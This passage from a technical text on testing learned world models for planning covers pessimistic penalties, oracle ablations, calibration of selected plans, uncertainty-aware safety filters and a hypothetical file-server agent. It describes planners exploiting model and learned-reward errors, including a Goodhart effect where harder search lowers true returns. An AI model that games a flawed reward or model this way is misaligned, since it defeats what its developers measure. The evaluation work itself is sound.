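If planners favor plans about which the model is most uncertain, an obvious response is to lower those plans' scores. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, made this idea standard in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. Both discourage the agent from entering states where the model is uncertain. MOPO does this with a penalty. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, MOReL sends highly uncertain transitions to an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave, and has strong guarantees on how far the resulting policy can fall short of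 the best one.

In the earlier example with 100 plans, one familiar plan was worth exactly 12, and the other 99 were worth 10, with prediction errors of standard deviation 2. If the planner subtracts a penalty of twice the standard deviation, or 4 points, from every uncertain prediction, it picks the familiar plan 87 per cent of the time instead of almost never. But if one of the uncertain plans is truly worth 14, its score after the penalty exceeds 12 only about 16 per cent of the time, so the planner usually passes over the best plan. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) makes the same criticism of pessimistic methods in general, which gain robustness by giving up exploration and generalisation.

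*Dream-MPC* reports that in the dog task, episodes with more disagreement between value networks tended to have lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93, but penalizing disagreement had mixed results. When Spieler and Behnke added a disagreement penalty to the already trained TD-MPC2, its average score over eight humanoid-robot tasks fell from 761 to 166. Nearly all of the loss came from one task, reaching for a point with the left hand, where the score dropped from 5,037 to 399. With a related planner, BMPC, the same penalty raised the score on a balancing task from 489 to 778 but cut the reaching score from 4,125 to 2,279.

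Pessimism also doesn't correct the model's errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to correct them with RENEW, a method in which people compare two imagined rollouts and pick the more realistic one. If annotators were instead asked which rollout is better at the task, they might choose an impossible one, such as a maze rollout in which the agent reaches the goal sooner by walking through a wall. RENEW retrains the model on the realism comparisons and concentrates the questions on states where an ensemble of networks disagrees.

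With 1,600 targeted comparisons, the share of correctly predicted transitions rose from 83.8 to 96.5 per cent in the smallest mazes and from 87.9 to 94.9 per cent in the largest. Choosing the comparisons at random gave 89.7 and 93.2 per cent. However, a program with access to the true dynamics supplied the answers in place of people, and the researchers measured prediction error and uncertainty rather than whether a planner could still exploit the model's errors. Learning a model from scratch also took about a million untargeted comparisons to match or beat training on 1,000 recorded transitions.

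MOPO, MOReL and RENEW all rely on the model's uncertainty being high where the model is wrong, and testers have to check separately whether it is. If all the networks in an ensemble make the same mistake, as they could about `backup-old`, a pessimistic planner would subtract nothing from the harmful plan's score, and RENEW would be unlikely to request a human comparison of it. Even if it did, a person comparing two transcripts would see the same empty reply to the delete command in both.

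## Checking the model's predictions and its stated uncertainty

Before anyone plans with a learned model, testers need to check its predictions and stated uncertainty against an oracle. They start the model and the environment in the same state, apply the same actions to both, and measure how much the results differ. How much they learn depends on which states and actions they choose.

The test cases should be whole situations that are new to the model. Testing on randomly withheld frames mostly measures memory, because two frames a tenth of a second apart in a robot recording are nearly identical, and the model may have trained on one of them. For the file server, the test cases should come from servers withheld entirely from training. *World-In-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested video models in simulated buildings and took the extra training data for those tasks from other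 buildings.

An evaluation should score each horizon separately, for example after 1, 5, 10 and 30 commands, with the model working from its own earlier predictions. It should also separately score the cases where a mistake would do damage, because an overall score can hide those errors. If 10,000 withheld commands include 20 deletions of folders that a symbolic link points to, a model that gets only those 20 wrong still scores 99.8 per cent.

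### Different actions from the same state

A recording contains only the action that somebody took, so it can't show what another action would have done. If careful administrators made the file-server recordings, nothing ever broke after a deletion, and a model that predicts "nothing breaks" after every command fits the recordings perfectly. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe the general problem. Let π(a | s) be the probability that whoever produced the data took action a in state s. A model can fit the data by learning

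T<sup>π</sup>(s′ | s) = Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

The model predicts the average result of the recorded behaviour, regardless of which action the planner is evaluating. Where the recorded behaviour always included the same action, this average and the true dynamics give identical predictions on every recorded step.

One example is Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. In expert recordings, an agent far from the block usually moves toward it. A model trained on these recordings did badly when the agent had to steer around the block instead, although the positions and movements were individually familiar.

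To look for this fault, Nam and colleagues hold the state fixed, replace the recorded action with others, and measure how much the model's internal prediction changes. In all four of their environments, the prediction changed less in regions where the experts' goal had narrowed their choice of actions. A small change is not always an error, because some actions have the same result, and an oracle can show whether they do. On the file server, testers can restore the sandbox from one snapshot four times, delete a different folder in each of three runs, and compress `logs` in the fourth. They can then check whether the model predicts the differences between the four results.

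In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) list ignoring the action as one of three kinds of hallucination. They trained a model on 427 hours of data from 210 tasks and concluded that fluent but wrong predictions come from combinations of states and actions that the data barely cover. A test set should therefore include many such combinations, even if they are rare in use. In *AnyGoal*, these combinations were hardest for models when objects touched. Even models given the exact state instead of images often had prediction errors ten to a thousand times as large on new tasks with contact, while their planning still worked on new tasks that only required moving through free space.

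### Predicted video compared with real robots

Testers can't restore a physical robot from a snapshot to try a second action. The benchmark *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) partly compensates by including recordings of many failed attempts. On these recordings, a model that has learned to expect fruit in the gripper after every grasping motion will be wrong whenever the real gripper missed.

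The benchmark has 335 recorded episodes from two kinds of robot, the AgiBot G2 and the YAM, and from human hands. The tasks are picking fruit, hanging a towel, pouring water and pulling a drawer. People controlled the robots in most episodes, and a learned policy controlled the AgiBot in 60. The human-operated episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts, of which about 40 per cent fail. Each model receives the opening observation and the full sequence of recorded actions, and generates a video to compare with the recording.

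Four metrics, each from 0 to 100, score the result. For physical state correctness, a vision-language model checks the last frame of each attempt against statements such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper". Interaction spatial alignment measures whether the arms or hands and the objects are in the same positions as in the real video. Key interaction area fidelity measures how closely those parts of the picture resemble the original. Multi-view action coherence applies only to models that generate several camera views and measures whether the robot is in the right place in all of them.

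Duan and colleagues tested seven models, five of them on the AgiBot. The scores below are for human-operated AgiBot episodes. The number before the slash is for the first 30 seconds, and the number after it is for the full episode.

| Model | Physical state correctness | Spatial alignment | Key area fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 / 60 | 81 / 73 | 68 / 56 |
| IRASim | 56 / 42 | 54 / 38 | 38 / 25 |
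| Cosmos 3 | 53 / 33 | 67 / 25 | 41 / 21 |
| DreamDojo | 53 / 38 | 54 / 18 | 44 / 25 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 / 38 | 57 / 29 | 41 / 23 |

The models predicted the robot's motion much better than the motion of the objects it touched. Over the first 30 seconds, IRASim scored 78.8 for arm alignment and 29.1 for object alignment, while Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. All seven models showed this gap in every setting. In one drawer-pulling example, the generated video scored 80.8 for spatial alignment, but its physical score was zero because it left open a drawer that the real robot had closed. A viewer who judges such a video by the arm's smooth, accurate motion will trust it too much.

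The best physical score for full episodes was 60, but about 60 per cent of the attempts succeeded, so a model that showed every attempt succeeding would score roughly the same without predicting a single failure. GE-Sim 2.0 had an advantage on the AgiBot because its underlying model had trained on an earlier robot from the same family. In the overall 30-second score, it led the next-best model by 19.9 points on the AgiBot and 6.8 on the YAM.

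The ranking depends on the horizon. Among the other four models, Cosmos 3 had the best overall score for horizons of up to 60 seconds, but IRASim overtook it at 70 seconds. Someone who tested only the first 30 seconds would pick Cosmos 3, the worse of the two for a two-minute task.

The benchmark's judge is itself a learned model, so its errors can affect the scores. When people compared pairs of generated videos, their preferences matched the metrics in 88 to 93 per cent of cases. The judge also accepted every statement about the real final frames, but this shows only that it doesn't reject correct outcomes. To test whether it rejects wrong ones, Duan and colleagues replaced the final frame of 40 attempts with one from the previous attempt, where the outcome was different. The physical score fell by 67.9 per cent on average. If the statements were all false for the substituted frames, a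 perfect judge would have lowered the score by 100 per cent. The judge may therefore accept about a third of wrong outcomes, which would make the physical scores in the table too high.

### Good predictions and good plans

*World-In-World* measures whether a video model helps an agent succeed. The agent proposes several plans, the video model generates what the agent would see under each, and a scoring program picks a plan. The agent carries it out in a simulated environment and plans again from what it sees there.

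In one task, the agent has to identify an object that is partly hidden or at an awkward angle, and can move to get a better view. Without a video model, it succeeded in 50.3 per cent of 551 episodes. Video models raised this to between 55 and 65 per cent, but the models that produced the most attractive pictures did not reliably help the most. Success was more closely related to how similar the predicted view was to what the agent would have seen after the action, which Zhang and colleagues call controllability.

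Additional training on recorded actions improved most of the models. With it, SVD, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reached a success rate of 61.0 per cent, compared with 59.5 per cent for the much larger Wan2.2 without it. But Runway Gen4, a commercial model that did not have this training, had the highest rate, 64.8 per cent. Generating about 11 futures per episode instead of 3 raised the retrained SVD's success rate from 53.4 to 61.0 per cent. A longer search exaggerates the chosen plan's predicted return, but it can still find better plans if the predictions are informative.

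With robot arms, how much the video models helped depended on the agent. A vision-language model succeeded in 89 of 200 episodes (44.5 per cent) on its own and 93 with the best video model, a difference that could easily be luck. A retrained SVD raised the success rate of a weaker agent, a network trained to generate arm movements, from 24.0 to 44.7 per cent, about the same as the vision-language model on its own. Zhang and colleagues suspect that contact with objects is harder to predict than a change of view, which fits the benchmark results on real robots.

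A success rate also depends on the program that scores the plans. In a navigation task, the agent reached its goal 35.4 per cent of the time without a video model. With predictions from the video model SVD, it succeeded 43.1 per cent of the time when a vision-language model scored the plans and 47.9 per cent when a simple measure of similarity to the goal image was used instead.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that developers train a learned model to make the recorded next states as likely as possible, but use it to obtain a high return. They compared likelihood and return across 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a running robot. Models that gave higher likelihoods to data from expert rollouts tended to earn higher returns, but likelihood on data from the whole range of states had no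 clear relationship with return.

In one experiment, researchers changed only the last layer of a cart model, which held about 1 per cent of the model's parameters. They searched for changes that lowered the controller's reward without lowering the likelihood of the validation data. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. A likelihood averaged over thousands of predictions can hide an error at the one moment that decides the outcome.

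Lambert and colleagues proposed giving more weight in training to states near the best trajectory, which helped when data were scarce but requires knowing that trajectory in advance. In *Mismatched No More* (2021), Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues instead train the model and the policy on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected return. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a taxonomy of such methods. Some models, such as DeepMind's MuZero, predict only what the planner needs, including rewards and values, and don't reconstruct observations.

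However, training a model for the task can make it less safe. Wang and colleagues note that two histories may lead to the same reward but differ in something an agent must know to act safely. For example, if a file-server model is trained only to predict how many gigabytes a command frees, its training does not reward it for representing symbolic links.

Prediction accuracy and planning success can still diverge. In one *AnyGoal* test, the agent moved through the same two rooms as in training but had to reach different goals. Prediction errors fell, but so did planning success for the models that worked from images. Models that received the agent's exact position planned as well as before. Nam and colleagues suggest that the image models' internal representations distorted the differences between positions, which the planner needed.

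### What a model's confidence means

An oracle's results can be random without being wrong. If the file-server agent sends the same archive over the unreliable network twice, one transfer may succeed and the other fail. Both results are correct because the sandbox is itself the test environment, so the oracle has no epistemic uncertainty about it. A learned model predicts the behavior of something outside itself and can be wrong, and its stated uncertainty can warn of this. A test program omits that warning if it samples one reply from the model and passes it to the agent as if a real computer had produced it. Even if an ensemble's predictions vary widely about how much space compressing a file will save, the agent sees only "14 GB saved" and has no reason to check.

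A model can express its uncertainty as a probability distribution over outcomes or through disagreement within an ensemble. Disagreement is less reliable over long rollouts in models that compress camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied a widely used design of this kind on four simulated control tasks. When a rollout began in an unfamiliar state, the model's predictions tended to drift back toward familiar latent states. Disagreement within the ensemble then fell, even though the predictions had moved away from the real outcomes. The model also overestimated returns when the familiar states had high rewards. A check after one step would miss this, so testers should compare uncertainty with actual error at each horizon.

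Conformal prediction uses the model's past errors to build a range around each new prediction. Suppose testers have compared 99 predictions of free disk space with the true values in the sandbox. They sort the errors by size and take the 90th smallest, say 1.5 GB. A range of 1.5 GB on either side of the next prediction will then contain the true value with a probability of at least 90 per cent, regardless of the model's internal structure. This holds if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. A case that the planner chose because its prediction looked unusually good is not exchangeable with 99 ordinary ones. Testers can then measure the coverage, which is the share of new outcomes that fall inside their ranges.

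### Calibration on the plans the planner selects

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot with calibrated confidence, which succeeds in 80 per cent of the trials for which it reports 80 per cent confidence. Testers usually check calibration with a reliability table, which groups forecasts by their stated probability and compares that probability with how often the predicted outcome occurred.

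Suppose the file-server model gives each of 400 plans a 90 per cent chance of breaking nothing. The testers run all 400 in the sandbox, restoring it between runs, and separate out the 100 plans that the planner would have selected.

| Plans with a 90% forecast | Number | Broke nothing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| Selected by the planner | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Passed over | 300 | 240 | 80% |

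The forecasts imply 10 failures among the 100 selected plans, but 40 fail. Correcting the forecasts from 90 to 75 per cent, as the first row suggests, would still predict only 25 failures. The selected plans do worse because, among plans with equal forecasts, the planner picks those predicted to free the most space, and that prediction can be high because the model leaves out a reason to keep a folder. The selection effect therefore also biases the probabilities. With 100 plans, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 60 per cent success rate is about 50 to 69 per cent, and even the upper end is far below 90. Testers have to repeat the measurement after changing the planner or lengthening its search, because the planner will then select different plans.

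The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the forecast came true and 0 if not, so lower is better. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 when it comes true and 0.81 when it doesn't. The average is 0.21 over all 400 plans and 0.33 over the selected ones. Forecasts at the correct rates of 75 and 60 per cent would have scored 0.1875 and 0.24. Miscalibration therefore adds 0.0225 to the score overall and 0.09, four times as much, on the selected plans.

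Good overall calibration can also hide a rare hazard. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 folder deletions a 99 per cent chance of being harmless, and 990 of them are, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated overall. If 20 of the folders had a symbolic link pointing to them, and all 10 harmful deletions were among those 20, then only half of the linked folders were harmless to delete, although the model gave each a 99 per cent chance.

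Testers should define such groups by something they can know before the deletion, such as whether a link exists. If they look only at deletions that did harm, even an ideal forecaster looks overconfident, because every forecast of safety in that group was followed by harm. To support a claim of 99 per cent safety at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, testers also need about 300 linked deletions with no failures. Ordinary recordings rarely contain that many linked deletions, so testers have to construct them.

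Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will distinguish its good predictions from its bad ones. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained a robot video model to estimate the probability that each small patch of a frame is accurate, using the Brier score and similar measures as training objectives. They report low calibration errors on withheld videos. But the correlation between confidence and error was only −0.37 in one version and −0.17 in another, where −1 would mean that confidence always fell as error rose. The theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only for situations like those in the training data.

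### Safety filters that use the model's uncertainty

Some robots have a latent safety filter, which uses a learned model to block dangerous actions. The filter predicts the latent state an action would lead to and estimates how close the robot would then come to failure, even if it took the best actions to avoid failing. If the estimated margin is too small, a fallback policy takes over.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, add the model's uncertainty to this estimate. Their filter, UNISafe, treats a prediction as a failure if an ensemble's disagreement about it exceeds a threshold, which they set by conformal prediction. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. The results are for 1,000 starting positions:

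| Filter | Success | Failure | Neither | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Using the uncertainty prevented a third of the remaining failures, but the filter intervened about five times as often and the robot ran out of time more often. In a simpler test with a simulated car, the calibrated filter detected 95 per cent of unsafe states, but only 43 per cent with a looser threshold.

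Seo and colleagues had only familiar situations to calibrate on, so their conformal guarantee limits how often the filter raises an alarm in those situations. It doesn't establish what share of new hazards the filter will catch.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) constructs a case in which UNISafe misses the hazard. A simulated car enters a slippery area where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. All the networks in the ensemble had learned the old speed, so their predictions still agreed, and the uncertainty stayed below the threshold until the car crashed. The paper's own filter compares each prediction with the next observation. When recent errors are large, it considers a wider range of possible states around the prediction and acts on the worst of them.

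One study tested four filters, including its own, in 480 runs on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the model received outdated camera images, the best of the other three filters prevented half as many failures as the study's own filter.

Their method also guarantees a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the range that the filter considers. With the settings from their simulated arm, the guarantee is that in at least 95 per cent of runs, this happens in at most 0.3 + 17/T of the T steps, or 47 steps in a run of 100. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts changing the robot's actions.

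*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a latent safety filter can respond only to information that the encoder, the network that compresses the observations, keeps in the latent state. If the encoder maps a full glass and an empty one to the same latent state, the filter has to allow a fast movement with both or block it with both. A stricter threshold then reduces spills only by also blocking harmless movements.

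Comparing predictions with observations also catches a mistake only if its effects are observed in time. On the file server, the silent deletion of `backup-old` would produce no measured error until the payroll program next tried to open its files.

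## Measuring planning by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics

Oracle ablation measures how much a learned model's errors hurt a planner's performance by running the same planner once with the learned model and once with the true dynamics. Checking the model's predictions shows where it is wrong, but not how much those errors affect planning.

For the file server, the procedure has five steps:

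1. Fix everything about the planner except its model: the search method, the number of candidate plans, the horizon, how often it replans, and the objective, which is the number the planner tries to maximise. Choose the starting snapshots, for example 100 of them.
2. From each snapshot, let the planner search with the learned model. Record the chosen plan and its predicted return.
3. Let the planner search again from the same snapshot, but this time run every candidate in the sandbox and restore the snapshot after each one. Record the chosen plan and its predicted return.
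4. Carry out both chosen plans in the sandbox, each from a fresh copy of the snapshot.
5. Report the predicted and actual return of each plan, and the difference between the two actual returns for each snapshot.

If the planner replans after every command, the two versions soon reach different states, so testers compare whole rollouts instead of single plans. Step 3 also needs care when outcomes are random. Suppose the sandbox simulates the unreliable network, where one transfer in ten times out. With the true dynamics, the planner can calculate that the risk is 10 per cent. But if the snapshot also restores the random-number generator, the planner can find out that this particular transfer will time out, which no model could predict. The final run should therefore use new random numbers.

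The difference between the actual returns is how much return this particular planner loses because of the model's errors. If the difference is small and both plans are bad, the fault is probably in the search or the objective. To tell which, testers need a plan that they know works and the score that the planner's objective gives it. In the invented results below, that plan is to delete `tmp` and `logs`, which earns 47 points. Each pair of numbers is the planner's score for its chosen plan, then the actual return.

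| Fault | With the learned model | With the true dynamics | Planner's score for the known good plan, with the true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses the symbolic link and the open file | 95, then −913 | 47, then 47 | 47 |
| The search tries too few plans | 25, then 25 | 25, then 25 | 47 |
| The objective counts gigabytes freed and ignores damage | 87, then −913 | 87, then −913 | 47 |

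In the first row, correct predictions fix the problem. In the second, they change nothing, and the planner chooses to delete only `logs`. The known good plan scores higher, so the planner would have chosen it if the search had found it. In the third row, the planner correctly predicts that deleting all three folders frees 87 GB, but that plan scores higher than the good one under the objective, so neither a better model nor a longer search would help.

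Real planners often have several of these faults at once, and the faults interact. A planner that compares only five plans may never find the one the model is most wrong about, so a bad model can look harmless until the search improves. The ablation is therefore worth repeating with several search budgets.

### Learned models compared with perfect simulators

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, ran the comparison on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball on a string in a cup, walking on two legs, and keeping a humanoid upright. They trained the models on 500 recorded episodes. The planner compared 200 or 500 action sequences at a time and replanned 50 or 100 times a second. They tuned the planner's settings on the simulator and reused them for all the learned models,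 which probably favored the simulator a little.

On every task except the humanoid, the planner scored only slightly lower with the best learned models than with the simulator. For walking, it averaged 921 out of 1,000 with the simulator and 869 with an ensemble of networks that each predicted a single next state. No learned model worked for the humanoid. The planner found movements that, according to the model, let the humanoid float in mid-air.

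The predicted returns show the exploitation more clearly than the actual ones. Predicted returns rarely exceeded actual returns when the planner used the simulator, but they often did with the learned models, especially on tasks where two moving bodies touch. In the ball task, the planner tried to get the ball into the cup through the bottom. The model had correctly predicted collisions between the ball and the cup for ordinary action sequences, so it would probably have passed a test on recorded episodes. Only the planner's search found a sequence for which the model predicted no collision.

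Combining networks that predict a single next state into an ensemble doubled the reward in the ball task and added up to 20 per cent elsewhere, but the planner still exploited the models. Prediction error was also a poor guide to which model to use. In the ball task, the planner did well only with models that took coarse time steps of about 1/25 of a second, although their error was about ten times that of models with steps half as long. Lutter and colleagues explain that the ball's exact path after a collision hardly matters, as long as the ball can't pass through the cup.

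In Go, MuZero planned with a learned model and matched the performance of AlphaZero, which searches with the actual rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020), which introduced MuZero, reported that this held even with 10 seconds of thinking time per move, although MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. A search a hundred times as long gives a planner many more chances to exploit an inaccurate model.

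MuZero probably avoided this because it learned from games it had played using its own search. When a model error made a bad move look good, MuZero played the move, and the result of the game exposed the mistake. Lutter and colleagues' models learned from recordings of a different agent, so they never got this correction. The Go comparison isn't a strict ablation, however, because the two systems trained separately and differ in more than the model.

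### Perfect predictions with a weak search

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, ran a strict ablation on two tasks in which the agent sees camera images, replacing only the learned predictor with the true dynamics. Their planner uses the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, samples new ones near those, and repeats this 30 times. It minimizes the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, both in the model's compressed representation.

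The success rate rose from 66.2 to 76.8 per cent when the task was to push a cube to a target. It fell from 87.7 to 85.5 per cent when the agent had to go through a doorway into another room, but with 600 episodes that drop could easily be chance. In nearly all the remaining failures (127 of 139 with the cube and 86 of 87 with the doorway), none of the candidates in either of the two recorded searches would have reached the goal.

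Improving the search helped much more. Gao and colleagues went back to the learned model, started the search from a similar demonstration, and added a learned score for promising actions. This raised the success rates to 94.7 per cent with the cube and 99.2 per cent with the doorway. The original success rate of 66.2 per cent for the cube would not, on its own, have shown that the search was the larger problem. With that search, a better predictor could have added at most about 11 points.

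The objective may also contribute to what are called search failures. The cross-entropy method samples new plans near the best-scoring ones so far, so the objective affects where it searches next. If no candidate gets through the doorway, a plan that ends against the wall next to the goal may score better than one that gets halfway to the door, and the search then concentrates on plans that end at the wall. This can happen even when the objective ranks a complete solution first.

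In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) added the check with a known solution. On Push-T, the block-pushing task, the planner failed 20 of 64 development tasks. They ran 900 of its candidates per task in the simulator and found that a perfect choice among them would have solved only 3 of the 20. In the other 17, the known solution scored better than all 900 candidates under the planner's own objective, so the planner would have chosen it if the search had found it. On a task with a wall and a single door, the known solution scored better than the planner's final candidates in 19 of 25 failures.

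The results were the opposite on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. With one of the two world models tested, the planner failed 67 of 112 tasks, and in all 67 it had tried at least one candidate that scored at least as well as the known solution. To find out whether the objective or the predictions were at fault, Jia and colleagues applied the same objective to the images that the simulator produced. A randomly chosen success then scored better than a randomly chosen failure 94 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent on predicted images, where chance would give 50 per cent. The fault therefore lay in the predictions rather than the objective.

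The diagnosis also indicated which remedy would work. With the same world model, quadrupling the search size raised successes on Push-T from 62 to 70 out of 96, but on Meta-World successes went from 45 to 43 out of 112. In another Meta-World test, the planner had 30 demonstrations to draw on for each of 168 new tasks. Using the model to choose among them solved at most 87 tasks, whereas averaging the 30 action sequences without the model solved 127.

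These differences might have come from the environments rather than the models, so Jia and colleagues also degraded the Push-T models by storing the numbers in the predictor with fewer bits, while keeping the tasks and the planner the same. For one model, the share of failures caused by misleading scores rose from 22 per cent at full precision to 80 per cent at 6 bits and 100 per cent at 3 bits. This is good evidence that the check responds to model quality. But the check needs a known solution for every task, and a planner meant to find new solutions will often face tasks without one.

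### Objectives that cannot see the goal

An oracle ablation can make a learned model look better than it is if the objective limits the planner's performance with both the learned model and the true dynamics. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a planner the real simulator for sixteen Meta-World tasks. The planner planned five steps ahead and scored each candidate by how close the hand and the objects came to a target position. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41 per cent when it was twenty steps away.

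At twenty steps, the learned model's success rate was 40 per cent, a one-point difference from the rate with the true dynamics. The difference is small because a five-step prediction can't reach a target twenty steps away, so good and bad candidates end up at similar distances from it and more accurate predictions help little. A tester who ran only this comparison might wrongly conclude that the model was almost perfect. Making the predictor 81 times as large did not increase the distance at which the model ranked actions reliably.

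Bringing the goal within the planning horizon did help. For distant goals, planning with the learned model succeeded in 30 per cent of episodes when it used short predictions and regular replanning. Predicting all the way to the goal raised this to 47 per cent, and giving the planner nearby subgoals from an expert demonstration raised it to 76 per cent. Alrasheed and colleagues also point out that good actions don't always bring the agent closer to the goal, since a gripper may have to move away from an object before it can grasp it. On the file server, an objective that counts only the space freed by the next three commands assigns no value to listing the symbolic links first, because that frees no space.

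*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) similarly concludes that the model needed no improvement in another two-room task, where a planner reached 94.0 per cent of goals 25 steps away but only 26.0 per cent of goals 100 steps away. The paper attributes the gap to the planner's objective. Among three versions of the model, the planner reached distant goals most often with the one whose one-step predictions were least accurate.

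The objective can also score the state at the wrong time step. When a planner replans after the first few actions of a sequence, the agent never follows that plan to its final state, but the objective may still score that state. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the state at the end of the executed actions instead repaired planning on Push-T and on a two-room task.

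In a harder version with a far door, where heading straight for the goal is misleading, the best single-number objective succeeded only 26.5 per cent of the time. When the planner instead chose waypoints and left the movements between them to a local controller, it succeeded between 78.8 and 92.7 per cent of the time. Vesessook and Yang conclude that a planner can fail even when the learned representation is usable. Retrieving the nearest recorded example was also effective on this task, so the waypoint results don't show that the planner was using the model especially well.

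### Replacing the reward

All of these ablations replace the predicted transitions. In the main experiments of *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) instead give the planner the true simulator and a learned reward. The reward is a network trained on people's judgments of which of two short episodes was better. Any drop in performance relative to a planner with the true reward therefore comes from the learned reward, not the world model.

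The planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour, makes 256 noisy copies of its plan, and weights them by their predicted reward. It then carries out the first action of the weighted average. A temperature setting controls how strongly it favors the highest-scoring copies, so testers can vary the strength of the search without changing anything else. For a simulated running cheetah robot, a stronger search raised the return from 884 to 980 with the true reward but lowered it from 480 to 262 with the learned reward.

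They then repeated the test with learned dynamics, which makes it possible to compare the cost of the two learned parts. These are the returns under the hardest search for the cheetah and for a robot arm that has to open a drawer:

| Dynamics | Reward | Cheetah | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 980 | 1,090 |
| Learned | True | 688 | 1,013 |
| True | Learned | 262 | 504 |
| Learned | Learned | 255 | 650 |
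| Imitating policy alone, without search | | 412 | 898 |

On both tasks, using a learned reward lowered scores far more than using learned dynamics. Searching still helped when only the dynamics were learned, but when only the reward was learned, searching was worse than not searching. On the drawer task, scores were higher with both learned than with only the reward learned. This may be chance, since each setup had only 10 to 20 runs, or the less accurate predictions of the learned dynamics may have made the reward's mistakes harder for the search to exploit.

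Ordinary accuracy checks did not detect this. One reward network, trained on 300 comparisons labelled by one of the researchers, agreed with 97 per cent of the held-out labels. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with a light search, but in none of the 20 runs with a harder one. Bakshi and Bose trace the failure to 55 pairs of episodes that the labeller could not tell apart. The planner has to choose between plans that are almost equally good, and in those cases the labels contained no information about which was better.

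They recommend testing a learned reward on the planner's own candidate plans. Another network for the drawer task, trained on 500 synthetic labels, was 88 per cent accurate on held-out comparisons, but its scores for the planner's candidates correlated only 0.07 with the true returns.

### Why an oracle planner can be beaten

The score with the true dynamics is the best that this planner managed with perfect predictions, not necessarily the best possible score. In Bakshi and Bose's test on a hopping robot, the planner used the true simulator and the true reward, yet searching harder lowered the return from 575 to 396. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead, and at the stronger search settings the robot usually fell over later than that, so the plans that led to a fall still looked good.

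Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) are careful about this distinction in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with hidden rules. An agent explores a world without a goal and can reset it any number of times. It then takes one of three tests: filling in the hidden part of a picture, noticing when a rule has changed, or reaching a target arrangement of the grid.

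The benchmark includes a reference agent that has the actual program behind each world. Warrier and colleagues treat its score on the first two tests as an upper bound for any method that works by predicting the next state, but they don't claim this for planning. To plan, the agent tries all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on (a breadth-first search), with limits of 10 on both depth and breadth. It therefore can't find a target that is 12 actions away, even with the true program, while a learned policy that tends to move toward the target might reach it.

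A random agent given up to 1,000 steps reached the target about 40 per cent of the time on average. It succeeded every time in nine of the worlds and never in thirteen. A planning score on this benchmark therefore means little without the random agent's score for the same world.

Warrier and colleagues also tested 517 people and five language models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3. The people did better than all five models on all three kinds of test. The comparison favors the people somewhat, since the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. Current models are much stronger than these five.

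People and the models also explored differently. People spent about an eighth of their actions on resets and another eighth on doing nothing and watching, whereas each model spent less than 7 per cent on the two combined. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, which is a sensible way to test a guess about a rule. An agent given the true dynamics doesn't have to discover the rules, so an oracle ablation can't measure how well the agent learns them.

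Testers can get closer to a real upper bound by enlarging the oracle planner's search until its score stops rising, lengthening its horizon, and including any known solutions among its candidates. In a small enough environment, they can compute the best plan exactly.

### Access to the truth during the test

Steps 3 and 4 of the ablation let the planner try actions and undo them, which it may not be able to do in use. A file-server agent that can test every deletion in a snapshot will learn that removing `backup-old` breaks payroll, provided that the snapshot includes the payroll program. Its score shows how much perfect foresight helps, not how the agent would do on a live server, where the first attempt counts. If the company will also give the agent a sandbox copy in daily use, the sandbox is part of the system, and the score is fair to the extent that the copy matches the server.

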